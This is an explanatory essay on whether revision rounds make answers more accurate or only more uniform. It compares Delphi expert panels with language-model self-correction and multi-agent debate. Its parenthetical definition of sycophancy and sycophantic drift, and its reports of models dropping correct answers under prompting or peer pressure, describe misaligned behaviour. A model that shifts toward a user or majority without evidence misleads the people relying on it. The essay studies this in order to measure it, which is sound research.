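# Whether repeated revision makes language models more accurate or only more conformist

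## How revision rounds work and how their effect is measured

In a revision round, a person or language model that has already answered a question answers it again. In the 1950s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, began using questionnaires to take experts through several such rounds, a procedure they named the Delphi method. Developers now do something similar with language models by asking a model to check its own answer, or by showing it other models' answers and asking it to update its own.

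In both settings, answers change between rounds, and groups tend to end up closer together than they began. Neither a changed answer nor growing agreement is enough to show that anyone has learned anything. An expert who moves towards the middle of the panel may have read a good argument, or may dislike standing out. A model that drops its answer after a request to check it may have found a mistake, or the request may have acted as a hint that there was one. The change looks the same either way, so the difficulty in measuring the effect of revision is mostly in choosing what to compare it with.

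The question "How many people were alive in 2000?" will serve as the example for every procedure below. The answer is about 6.1 billion, or 6 billion to the nearest billion.

### A Delphi panel

Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, used this same question, which was a forecast for her experts, to show how a panel works. In the first round, each expert gives an estimate and rates their own competence on the question from 1 to 4. The organisers calculate the median (the middle estimate when they are ranked) and the interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the estimates. In the second round, the experts see these figures, revise their estimates if they wish, and give reasons. In her example, experts with low estimates mentioned birth control, rising prosperity and war, while those with high estimates mentioned medical advances and better farming. In the third round, the experts read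 a summary of these reasons and say which they find unconvincing, and why. In the fourth, they read the counter-arguments and give their final estimates, whose median is the panel's answer.

The experts never learn who gave which estimate. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) explains that this anonymity was meant to weaken the influence of dominant individuals. Between rounds, the organisers pass on a summary instead of letting the experts talk freely. This controlled feedback was meant to reduce "noise", Dalkey's word for talk that serves personal or group interests more than the problem. Using a statistic, such as the median, as the group's answer was meant to reduce the pressure to conform. A median can be calculated however far apart the final estimates are, so nobody has to give in.

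Panels today usually have 5 to 20 experts and a facilitator, and two or three rounds are usually enough, according to OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook. The rounds end when the spread of the forecasts has fallen to a satisfactory level. This rule is practical because the true answer is not yet known when the forecasts are made, as with a 1968 forecast of the population in 2000. But a panel can satisfy the rule and still be badly wrong, because the spread measures only how closely the forecasts agree.

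### A model revising its own answer

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) defined intrinsic self-correction as revision without external feedback, such as a test result, a tool's output or a retrieved document. Their procedure uses three prompts: the model answers the question, reviews its answer and describes any problems, and then answers the question again with its review in the context. Each further round repeats the last two steps, so one round takes three calls to the model and two rounds take five.

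For a model, the population question is now a question of fact rather than a forecast. The model might first answer 5 billion, then change to 6 billion after its review identifies 5 billion as a figure from the 1980s. It might also change a first answer of 6 billion to 5 billion.

Huang and colleagues print examples of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 making both helpful flips, from a wrong answer to a right one, and harmful flips, from right to wrong. In one problem, a woman invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, at $2 a bag, because a quarter of her guests will not come. The model subtracted the absent quarter and then multiplied by 0.75 as well, which gave $18. On review, it removed the second reduction and reached the correct answer, $24. In another problem, a man eats two yogurts a day, priced at four for $5, and the model has to find the cost over 30 days. Its first answer,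 $75, was right, but on review it described a mistake that did not exist and changed its answer to $37.50. In both cases, Huang and colleagues prompted the model to find problems with its answer, which suggests that there are some. They also tried prompts that left open whether the answer was correct.

### Several models in debate

In multi-agent debate, several model instances, often copies of one model, answer a question separately. Each instance then receives the others' answers and reasoning, along with a prompt to update its own answer. This step can be repeated any number of times. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) mainly used three instances and two rounds of debate.

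Suppose three instances of a language model estimate the world population in 2000 at 6, 5 and 5 billion. After a round of debate, all three may give 6 billion because the first answer had better reasoning behind it, or 5 billion because the first instance adopted the majority's answer.

A transcript does not always show whether an instance reworked its answer or copied another's. Du and colleagues give an example in which two instances count the gems in a chest: 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One instance answered 225 and the other 595, which is correct. After reading the other solution, the first instance changed its answer to 560, having corrected the number of rubies but not the number of emeralds. One round later it changed its answer to 595. The intermediate answer of 560 suggests that it was reworking the sum, since copying would have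 produced 595 immediately. In the last step, though, it only stated that it agreed with the other instance, so the transcript does not show whether it copied the final answer.

### What to compare a debate with

The simplest alternative to a debate is a majority vote, which collects several answers without any communication and takes the most common one. In the population example, the vote is two to one for 5 billion, which is wrong. A vote takes little compute and becomes more accurate with more voters if their errors are not all the same, so a fair comparison gives the debate and the vote the same number of answers. Huang and colleagues count nine responses when three instances answer once and then debate for two rounds, so that debate should be compared with a vote among nine.

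Even then, a debate differs from a vote in two ways, because the models have seen one another's answers and have also had another look at the question. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects with a reflection control, in which the same models revise their answers to the same questions for the same number of rounds. They receive the same message at each round, but without the other models' responses. If the three instances go from 6, 5, 5 to 6, 6, 5 on their own, then a second look was enough to change the majority answer, and if a debate ends at 6, 6, 6, only the last switch can be attributed to seeing the other answers.

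The control is also what gives the word conformity a testable meaning. Conformity is a change of answer towards what others said that would not have happened without seeing it. For a single answer nobody can observe what would have happened, but over many questions the rate of such changes in debate, minus the rate under reflection, gives an estimate. (Sycophancy is a related tendency, in which a model agrees with its user at the expense of accuracy. Sycophantic drift is movement towards the user's position over several turns without new evidence.)

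*Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) listed three causes of convergence in a panel: social pressure, rethinking, and the transfer of information. By then, RAND had questioned a control group twice without feedback. Subtracting the change in a reflection control removes the effect of rethinking but leaves the effects of pressure and information mixed together. Separating those takes further experiments that change what the messages contain.

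### Counting the changes

When a question has a known answer, revision has four possible outcomes: a right answer can stay right or turn wrong, and a wrong answer can turn right or stay wrong. The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. Because the two rates have different denominators, the net change in accuracy also depends on the share of answers that were right before revision.

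Take N questions and call the initial accuracy a, the recovery rate r and the harm rate h. At the start N × (1 − a) answers are wrong, and revision corrects N × (1 − a) × r of them. The other N × a answers are right, and revision spoils N × a × h of those. Answers that stay right or stay wrong do not affect the total. Subtracting the losses from the gains and dividing by N gives

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

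Zhang (2026) states the identity in this form in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, a study of 29 models. The identity holds by arithmetic for any set of answers scored before and after revision.

Suppose revision corrects 30% of wrong answers and makes 5% of right ones wrong, and we apply it to 1,000 questions from two different starting points.

| | Starts at 50% | Starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|
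| Right, stays right | 475 | 855 |
| Right, turns wrong | 25 | 45 |
| Wrong, turns right | 150 | 30 |
| Wrong, stays wrong | 350 | 70 |
| Final accuracy | 62.5% | 88.5% |

Revision is six times as likely to fix a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one. The weaker model gains 12.5 points, but the stronger one loses 1.5 because it has few wrong answers to fix and many right ones to spoil.

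Revision raises accuracy when (1 − a) × r is larger than a × h, that is, when the recovery rate exceeds the harm rate multiplied by a / (1 − a). Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that this multiplier is 3 at an initial accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%. At 95%, if the harm rate is above one in nineteen, revision lowers accuracy even if it corrects every initial error. The break-even initial accuracy is r / (r + h), or about 86% with the rates in the table.

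A before-and-after total doesn't show how many answers were corrected and how many were spoiled. In one of the self-correction tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 went from 191 to 183 correct answers out of 200. Reitich notes that these totals fit anything from no corrections and 8 spoiled answers to 9 corrections and 17 spoiled answers. A model that cannot find its errors would produce the first pattern, while a model that repairs all its errors but spoils many correct answers would produce the second. These problems call for different remedies, and distinguishing them requires a record of each answer before and after revision.

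The rates also depend on the whole setup, not just the model. In an experiment by Reitich, Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again with worked solutions from another model, Mistral, to refer to. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Even correcting all 81 would not have made up for the 114 it spoiled. When the roles were reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 right ones, raising its accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%.

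For the same reason, the table's constant 30% is a simplification. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that the strongest model tested, with an accuracy of 94%, corrected only 16.7% of its errors, while two weaker models corrected 26.8% and 29.1%. The errors a strong model still makes may be the hard ones. By the break-even condition, revision lowers the 94% model's accuracy if it spoils more than about 1.1% of the model's right answers.

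The way answers are scored can also distort all of these numbers. Scoring programs have to find the final answer in a model's text, and they usually mark a response as wrong if they can't find one. If the first response breaks off before the answer and the second gives the correct one, the score counts this as a correction, although the reasoning may not have changed. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026), which tested mostly small models, separated such cases from changes between two readable answers. In the 12 combinations of model and task with an appreciable share of unreadable answers, the format effects were larger than the changes in content. A different prompt could turn an apparent loss into an apparent gain for the same model on the same task. Batra and colleagues deal with this by comparing accuracy only on questions where every relevant answer is readable.

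### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement has to be measured separately from these rates, by the spread of the estimates on a Delphi panel or by the share of questions on which all models give the same answer.

Dalkey (1969) argues for distinguishing convergence from accuracy. Five experts might estimate the world population in 2000 at 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6.5 and 8 billion. The median is 5.5 billion, about 0.6 billion too low. If everyone then moves to the median, the panel converges completely, but its answer is exactly as wrong as before. For the median to move, somebody has to cross it. If the expert at 5 reads the arguments about falling death rates and moves to 6.2 while the others stay put, the median becomes 6.2, only 0.1 billion off. The panel is then much more accurate but has hardly converged, since its estimates still range from 4.5 to 8.

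Language models can produce something close to the first case. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven models from different companies judged whether pieces of computer code were correct, first separately and then in debate. One round of debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2% but changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. On a separate matched set of 280 items, having the models reconsider their verdicts without any peers reproduced 79.6% of the rise in unanimity. A study without this reflection control would have attributed nearly all of the rise to debate. The round-by-round figures cover only the 291 of 600 items on which all seven models gave readable verdicts in every round. The excluded items were far more likely to have closely split verdicts at the start, so the figures show more agreement than the full set would.

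Wrong unanimity, in which all members of a group give the same wrong answer, is the outcome to watch for, and accuracy alone doesn't measure it. If a panel of three gets 2 of 10 questions wrong with one dissenter each time, and after a debate gets the same 2 wrong with no dissenter, its accuracy stays at 80% but its wrong unanimity rises from zero to 20%. This matters to anyone who doesn't already know the answers, because disagreement on the panel gives them a reason to check. In Shu's experiment, at least one member dissented on about two thirds of the panel's errors before the debate, but by the third round every wrong verdict was unanimous.

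## The view that revision corrects errors

The main argument for revision rounds is that a first answer rarely draws on everything the answerer knows. Dalkey gives the example of estimating how many votes Kennedy won in Texas in the 1960 presidential election. Someone who has never seen the figure may still have an idea of the state's population, and may know that Texas usually voted Democratic but was largely Protestant, while Kennedy was Catholic. A quick estimate might use only one of these facts. If most of the group gave a much higher number, the person has a reason to look for what the estimate left out.

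A group also has information that no single member has. Dalkey called it a tautology that several heads contain at least as much relevant information as one, but noted that the same is true of misinformation. So the view needs evidence that further rounds bring out more information than misinformation. In *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968), Dalkey reported that accuracy rose over the rounds wherever the researchers could check it. He published the detailed figures a year later.

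### The RAND experiments

In the spring and summer of 1968, Dalkey's team paid students, most from UCLA, to answer almanac questions, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The team wanted questions whose answers the students could estimate but not recall, and that the team could look up. Typically, a group answered 20 questions, saw the median and quartiles of its answers, and answered again. The students received no outside facts between rounds, so any gain in accuracy had to come from what the group already knew.

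The first answers to the same question often varied by a factor of 10,000. The second answers were much closer together. To test whether they were also more accurate, Dalkey compared the group median before and after one revision on 220 questions. The median became more accurate on 89 questions, less accurate on 51, and was equally accurate on 80. So when its accuracy changed, it improved 64% of the time. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. None of the eleven groups in the comparison had more losses than gains.

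Dalkey tested whether the students would have done just as well by thinking again on their own. Two groups answered twice without seeing any feedback. One group waited 24 hours between rounds, and its median improved on nine questions and got worse on nine. The other waited half an hour, and its median improved on four and got worse on seven. A control group that saw the medians and quartiles improved on eight and got worse on five. These numbers are small, but neither group without feedback improved overall. More time per question didn't help either, since students made the smallest errors with about 30 seconds and did worse with one or two minutes.

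So if the students had unused knowledge, asking them again was not enough to bring it out. They seem to have needed the other answers, and even those did not always help. When the two groups received feedback in a third round, the half-hour group improved on nine questions and got worse on five, but the 24-hour group improved on six and got worse on six, again showing no net gain.

Changing the first question had a larger effect. In two experiments, Dalkey asked for a low, a middle and a high estimate instead of a single number. In one, with 30 students, the group median improved on 10 questions after feedback and got worse on only one, the best result of the series. Perhaps giving a range made the students consider more of what they knew. But the experiment had no control group, so Dalkey could compare it only with his other groups.

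### Holdouts and swingers

A group can improve even when its members learn nothing except what the others think. For each question, Dalkey divided the students into "holdouts", who kept their first estimate, and "swingers", who changed it. The holdouts tended to be more accurate from the start. If the swingers move towards the centre of the group, the group's average moves towards the holdouts' estimates, and so usually towards the truth.

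Suppose five experts estimate the world population in 2000 at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 6 billion. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. The experts learn that their median estimate is 5 billion, and two of them change their estimates to 5 billion.

| | Estimates (billions) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 3, 4, 5, 6, 6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| The two lowest move to 5 | 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 5.4 | 5 |
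| The two highest move to 5 | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 4.4 | 5 |

When the two lowest experts move, the error of the mean falls from 1.3 to 0.7 billion, even though neither has learned anything about population. When the two highest move, the error rises to 1.7 billion. The panel converges in both cases, but whether its mean becomes more accurate depends on which experts move.

*How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (Tian, Wang and Bullo, 2022) shows the same thing mathematically for people who repeatedly average their estimates with other people's. If everyone is equally central in the network, influence makes the group more accurate when its more accurate members are harder to sway, and less accurate when they are easier to sway.

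Later experiments support Dalkey's assumption about holdouts. In *Crowd control*, people made estimates, saw other people's, and could then revise. Those who changed their estimates less had made more accurate first estimates. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, used this pattern to develop a method that improves a group's estimate by identifying the people who resist influence.

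This does not necessarily mean that holdouts know more. Dalkey's holdouts clustered around the median, where they had the least reason to move. If the median is fairly accurate, anyone near it will be too, whether through knowledge or luck. *Crowd control* also attributes part of its result to this effect of distance. Dalkey also found that the students who rated their own knowledge or confidence highest were no more accurate than the whole group.

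The explanation has a bigger gap. Dalkey's main result concerns medians, but the median in the table is 5 billion in every row because no estimate crossed it. Dalkey concluded that something besides convergence had to be involved.

He saw further evidence of this when he compared the whole group's average with that of its holdouts. The whole group's average was more accurate on 94 questions in the first round and on 125 in the second. Convergence alone can let a group overtake its holdouts, although Dalkey argued that it could not. If the true population had been 5.4 billion, the panel in the second row would have been exactly right, and more accurate than its holdouts, who averaged about 5.7 billion, without any new information.

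Dalkey's other evidence is better. Among students equally far from the median, those further from the true answer changed their estimates more. The students could not have learned from the median which side the truth was on, so some of them must have used other knowledge. Dalkey called this knowledge "residual information" that remained in the group after the first round. He admitted that his data did not show how feedback led them to use it.

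### Dalkey's reservations

Dalkey compared the median and the true answer to two forces pulling on each student. The median's pull was much stronger, and for most estimates it almost completely overwhelmed that of the true answer.

As a result, the spread of the answers shrank more than their error did. In the first round, the average error was nearly proportional to the spread. In the second round, the error was larger relative to the spread, so the groups' accuracy had improved less than their agreement suggested. Dalkey thought the groups had converged too much. He suggested telling each student only where their estimate ranked in the group, which would give them a reason to reconsider but no number to move to.

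Groups that were already very accurate tended to get worse because they had little left to correct. A strong model can lose accuracy in revision for much the same reason. Dalkey thought it might be better to skip the second round on questions that a group had already answered very accurately, if the organisers could identify them in advance.

More rounds did not reliably help either. In one experiment, small groups went through four rounds, and their answers were most accurate in the second and got worse after that. Some of the later rounds also included the students' reasons for their estimates. In a separate experiment, a group that read such reasons improved no more than a group that did not. This is a difficulty for the view, because reasons are the most obvious way for one member's knowledge to reach another. But the students were passing on opinions, and Dalkey suspected that hard facts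 might work better, though he did not test this.

His figures for individual students look much more impressive than those for the groups. Most of that improvement came from students with extreme first answers who moved towards the median. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) shows that individuals can improve on average even while their group gets worse. With squared errors, the arithmetic is

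average individual error = error of the group's mean + variance of the estimates

In the population example, the average squared error of the five experts starts at 3.05. If they all settle on 4.5 billion, it falls to 2.56 because the variance disappears. But the group's mean moves from 4.8 to 4.5 billion, further from the truth. So a study that scores individuals can report an improvement even though the panel's answer has become worse.

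Finally, the subjects were students answering almanac questions, while working panels consist of experts and often make forecasts. Dalkey saw signs that forecasts behaved similarly, but warned against carelessly applying the results to expert panels.

### Later evidence from human panels

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, counted the results of studies that compared Delphi panels with other methods. Delphi panels did better than "statistical groups", which combine separate estimates without feedback, in 12 studies, did worse in 2 and tied in 2. Against ordinary discussion groups, they did better in 5 comparisons, did worse in 1 and tied in 2. They had no consistent advantage over other structured group methods.

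A record of 12 to 2 is unlikely to be luck, and it is the broadest support for the view from human panels. But the tally counts narrow and large wins equally, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a panel gains. It also doesn't show why the panels won. Some of the gain could come from less accurate members moving towards the centre, without anyone using new information.

Rowe and Wright also found it hard to generalise about Delphi, because the laboratory versions differed from the original method in important ways, including how much the panellists knew and what feedback they received. They thought a panel run to the ideal specification might do better than the laboratory ones. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published alongside their review, notes that validation studies were few and often left out the relevant conditions. Rowe and Wright wanted researchers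 to study more closely how individual panellists change their minds.

*Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) takes the word "virtuous" from Dalkey's idea of a pull towards the truth. In the study, 252 people answered ten yes-or-no questions about future events. Each person then read between 6 and 18 answers with reasons, two thirds of which disagreed with their own, and could revise. Even in the conditions with the most changes, people changed only slightly more than one answer in ten. Changes for the better and for the worse roughly balanced out, and people with low confidence were no more likely to change their answers than people with high confidence.

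This is a poor result for the view, but the test was hard. The majority always disagreed with the participant, whether the participant was right or wrong, so its answer gave no clue to which answer was correct. On a real panel, the majority may well be right more often than not. Bolger and colleagues came closer to testing whether people can pick out the better reasons, and on these questions they mostly couldn't. Participants also had to answer yes or no, so they couldn't make small revisions as Dalkey's students could.

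### Self-Refine

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to language models in *Self-Refine*. They compared their method to the way people write. Someone drafts an email that reads "Send me the data ASAP", notices that it sounds rude, and rewrites it. Self-Refine is a form of intrinsic self-correction, with up to four rounds. The prompts include examples of good feedback, which identifies a specific problem and proposes a specific change.

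The method did very well on some tasks and almost nothing on others. These are the scores for GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time:

| Task | First output | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue responses | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Sentences using 20 to 30 required concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The dialogue scores add up to 100 because a judge chose between the first response and the refined one. Two equally good responses would score 50 each. The judge clearly favored the refined responses, choosing them about three times as often as the originals, but these scores measure preference rather than accuracy. The other rows measure something more definite, such as how many of the required concepts a sentence covers.

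To check whether the model had simply benefited from more attempts, Madaan and colleagues also had ChatGPT write four separate outputs without feedback. Human judges still preferred the refined version to all four. The content of the feedback also mattered when ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment. It scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

In mathematics, the models seldom detected their own errors. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of its first answers was that everything looked good, although about a quarter of them were wrong. Even if every answer it objected to was wrong, it approved roughly three quarters of its errors. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gains rose to more than 5 percentage points, so the models could repair some of their mistakes once these were pointed out. A missing concept in a sentence is much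 easier to spot than a wrong step in a calculation that otherwise reads well.

Self-Refine has not done well on reasoning tasks since then. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Rahmani, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran one step of it on five sets of puzzles and mathematics problems as a baseline for their own method. Average accuracy fell from 30% to 25% for GPT-4o-mini, from 73% to 70% for o3-mini and from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1. Only GPT-4o improved, from 34% to 36%. They wanted to show that their own method did better, but the losses fit the results Huang and colleagues reported in 2023. Other researchers have trained models to correct themselves instead of relying on prompts.

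### The first debates between models

A model that cannot find its own mistakes might still find them when shown another answer. This setup is the closest parallel to Dalkey's panels, where feedback from the group seemed to correct errors that panelists could not correct by reconsidering alone. Du and colleagues tested the idea by having three copies of ChatGPT debate for two rounds.

| Accuracy (%) | Arithmetic | School mathematics | General knowledge |
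|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0 | 77.0 | 63.9 |
| One model reviewing its answer | 72.1 | 75.0 | 57.7 |
| Majority vote of three | 69.0 | 81.0 | not tested |
| Debate | 81.8 | 85.0 | 71.1 |

Debate did better on all three tasks, while a model reviewing its own answer did better on one and worse on two. Some debates also reached the right answer when every first answer was wrong, which a majority vote among those answers cannot do.

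One such debate was between ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. They had to work out how long it takes to download a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute if, 40% of the way through, the computer takes 20 minutes to restart and the download has to begin again. ChatGPT correctly counted 40 minutes before the restart, but then added only the time for the remaining 120 GB, and answered 120 minutes. Bard left out the first 40 minutes and also subtracted part of the file, and answered 100. But Bard had also written that the whole file takes 100 minutes. After reading this, ChatGPT added 40, 20 and 100 and got the correct answer, 160 minutes. Each model had part of the solution, much as Dalkey imagined for the members of a panel. This single example cannot rule out that ChatGPT would have found the mistake by trying again alone.

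Du and colleagues also found something like Dalkey's excess of convergence. Prompts that made the models less willing to change their answers led to longer debates and better final answers. When all copies of a model agreed on a fact from the start, persuading one of them to change its answer was very hard, but they changed more easily on facts the model was unsure of. This resembles the pattern of holdouts and swingers, and it would help accuracy as long as the answers the models kept were correct. But the debates sometimes settled on a wrong answer, which the models then confidently affirmed.

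The evidence for debate was weaker than the table suggests. Each column rests on only 100 questions, and debate's lead over the vote in school mathematics, 85 to 81, is within the margin of error. The arithmetic result is much clearer, but the vote used three answers and the debate used nine, so some of the lead may have come from the extra computation. Du and colleagues left out the vote for general knowledge on the grounds that the responses were hard to compare. That is a fair reason for the biographies they also tested, but the general knowledge questions were multiple choice, so a vote would have been easy to take.

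Later results have been less encouraging, as in Shu's experiment, where debate barely changed accuracy.

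## The view that revision mainly produces agreement

Shu's seven models became almost unanimous without becoming noticeably more accurate, so new knowledge probably doesn't explain their agreement. On the second view of revision, this is the normal result, because asking someone to answer again, or showing them what the majority thinks, suggests that they should change their answer but gives them little information about which answer is correct.

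In ordinary conversation, "Are you sure?" is evidence of a mistake, because people ask it more often when they doubt an answer. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being right, and listeners question 60% of wrong answers but only 15% of right ones. The odds that the answer is right start at 4 to 1, and the question multiplies them by 15/60, which lowers the chance to 50%. In a revision round, though, the organiser asks everyone again, whether their answers were right or wrong, so the chance should stay at 80%. Anyone who reacts as they would in conversation will give up good answers for no reason.

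A majority is better evidence than a bare request to revise, but it is easy to overrate. Three copies of a model may all put the world population in 2000 at 5 billion because they learned the same outdated figure from the same text. Their three answers then provide no more evidence than one. Human panels have the same problem when all the experts have read the same reports.

### Why people follow a majority

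In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch tested whether people would follow a majority that was plainly wrong. He asked students in small groups which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one member of each group were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they gave the same wrong answer aloud before the real participant's turn.

The 123 participants went along with the wrong answer on about 37% of those trials, although people who did the task alone made almost no errors. About a quarter of the participants never gave in. When one of Asch's helpers gave the right answer, participants followed the majority only about a quarter as often.

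Some participants told Asch they had decided that the majority must be right. Others knew it was wrong but did not want to stand out. Psychologists still use Deutsch and Gerard's (1955) terms for these motives. Informational influence means accepting other people's answers as evidence about reality, and normative influence means going along with others to meet their expectations. In Deutsch and Gerard's version of Asch's experiment, some participants sat behind partitions and answered anonymously by pressing a button. They still followed the wrong majority, but less often than participants who sat face to face. Participants also gave in more often when they had to judge the lines from memory, which left them less sure of their answers.

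A Delphi panel removes much of the normative influence, since nobody knows who gave which estimate. Informational influence remains, and a panel could hardly work without it, because it is how experts learn from one another. Informational influence does harm when people treat the group's answer as better evidence than it is.

Deutsch and Gerard found that participants conformed much less if they had written down their own answer before learning what the others thought. Delphi panellists also commit to an answer first, but in the next round the facilitator explicitly invites them to change their minds.

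### Sackman's critique

Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974) was written at RAND, where the Delphi method was developed. Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies and recommended that companies and governments stop using the method until experiments had shown that it worked. He charged, among other things, that it produced "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". By real consensus he meant agreement that people reach by educating one another, through new information and open argument. He argued that showing panellists the median in effect tells them the "correct" answer. Even stubborn panellists may also give in to avoid another tedious round of the same questions.

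Sackman noted that in Dalkey's experiments, showing panellists only the group's median brought them together as effectively as showing them the median with reasons. If panellists converged because they were learning from one another's reasons, seeing those reasons should have made some difference.

He compared the process to an experiment from the 1930s by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. People in a completely dark room watched a fixed point of light that seemed to drift. When they watched alone, they gave very different estimates of how far it moved. When they watched together and heard one another's estimates, they converged on a common figure within about three sessions. The light never moved, so they could not have been sharing knowledge of its movement. A group can therefore converge over several rounds, much as a Delphi panel does, even when there is no true answer to converge on.

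Sackman's other main piece of evidence was a study from the same decade by Douglas McGregor, who asked people to predict the next year's membership of the Communist Party of the United States. One group of 246 people answered first without any figures, then again after seeing false figures for the past five years, each five times too large. Another group of 376 people saw the correct figures.

| Information | Middle half of the predictions | Predictions from 150,000 to 200,000 |
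|---|---|---|
| No figures | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 7% |
| Correct figures | 33,000 to 38,000 | 0.3% |
| Figures five times too large | 160,000 to 180,000 | 76% |

False figures narrowed the spread of predictions almost as much as true ones, so the narrow spread didn't show that the predictions were accurate. Sackman thought the last row was roughly comparable to a second Delphi round. But McGregor presented his figures as past membership numbers, which people had good reason to trust, whereas a median only summarizes opinions. The false figures even improved some predictions. Before seeing them, 30% of the group had predicted at least a million members, which was much further from the truth than 170,000.

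Other researchers came closer to the Delphi procedure by giving panels fictitious first-round results. *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) cites three such studies, and in all of them the panel's average opinion moved towards the invented figure. These studies show that panellists trust the feedback enough to follow it when it is false, but not that following genuine feedback is a mistake, since a genuine median contains some of what the other panellists know.

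Panellists may also have little reason to prefer their own answers to the median. Sackman timed himself on a Delphi questionnaire with 207 questions and finished in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds a question. He told its director that he had no confidence in his answers. Speed alone need not be the problem, since Dalkey's students did best with about 30 seconds a question, but they were estimating almanac facts, while Sackman was answering questions about the future of communication services in the home.

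Agreement can even grow without anyone changing an answer, if the people who disagree leave. OBrien mentions one study that lost about 80% of its participants, and Sackman mentions another in which those who dropped out were more critical of the study than those who stayed. If five experts estimate the world population at 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6.5 and 8 billion, the range shrinks from 3.5 to 2 billion when the expert who answered 8 stops replying.

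Sackman also described a panel that converged on the wrong answer. Before the 1952 presidential election, seven panellists answered four rounds of questions about the result and settled on Adlai Stevenson, but Dwight Eisenhower won easily. One election is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a panel can move from uncertainty to a shared mistake over several rounds.

Sackman's account is hard to reconcile with Dalkey's main result, because convergence alone cannot explain why the median improved more often than it got worse. He answered that almanac questions are a poor guide to long-range forecasts. That is a fair warning about forecasts, but it does not explain why the medians moved towards the truth.

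### The replies to Sackman

Olaf Helmer, one of the method's inventors, called the report a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested on misconceptions. According to OBrien, Helmer still accepted that many criticisms of Delphi were justified and that the method needed more research. The journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an entire 1975 issue to responses.

In that debate, Joseph Coates argued that Sackman had missed the purpose of Delphi, which was to collect considered judgment on questions that data could not yet settle, so he thought it made little sense to hold it to the standards of a psychological test. Peter Goldschmidt agreed that many Delphi studies were poor, but objected that a badly run study discredits the people who ran it rather than the method.

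Goldschmidt's objection has some merit. Sackman admitted that he had not surveyed all the applications, and described his conclusion that most Delphi results were probably unreliable as "suggested, but not proven". Coates's defence is less helpful on whether further rounds make a panel more accurate. A panel may help a decision-maker by setting out the range of expert opinion, but the first round already does that.

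In the evidence O'Brien collected three years later, Delphi panels beat committees in some comparisons and lost to them in others. One of the studies he reviewed concluded that the rounds after the first narrowed the spread of answers but added little other useful information.

### Woudenberg's review

Fred Woudenberg's *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991) reviewed quantitative uses of Delphi and found no evidence that the method was more accurate than other ways of combining judgments, or that panels reached consensus by spreading information among their members. The existing data suggested to him that consensus came mainly from pressure to conform, conveyed to each panellist through the group's median. Häder's *Zur Evaluation der Delphi-Technik* (1996) reports that Woudenberg thought accuracy depended largely on other things, such as the skill of the group's leader, the participants' motivation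 and the quality of the instructions.

The later count in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* favoured Delphi over separate estimates, which weakens the first of these findings. It does not weaken his explanation of consensus, because a panel can become more accurate even if most of its agreement comes from conformity.

Häder found that combination in his own tests. In 1994 and 1995, he asked panels of 20 and 32 people to estimate, over three rounds with feedback, how the public had answered survey questions. In 159 of 192 comparisons between rounds, the answers moved more towards the group's average than towards the true figure. Yet the group's error fell on 37 of the 58 tasks and grew on the other 21.

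These results are compatible because moving towards the average often means moving towards the truth. Suppose an expert puts the world population in 2000 at 3 billion, sees an average of 5 billion and changes to 4.5 billion. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, so the expert's error has fallen from 3.1 billion to 1.6 billion, even though the new estimate is closer to the average than to the truth. A strong pull towards the group is therefore weak evidence against revision unless the group's answer fails to improve.

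Häder rejected conformity as the main explanation. He suggested that people have a rough idea of how good their first estimates were, so they revise the ones they are unsure of and repeat the others. This would explain his results, but he inferred it from research on memory and judgment rather than observing it in his panels. The gains depended heavily on the type of question. Error fell on 9 of 10 tasks about questions with four possible answers, but on only 3 of 8 about questions with two. On 12 of the 58 tasks, the true figure lay outside the range of the final estimates.

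### Lorenz's experiment and its critics

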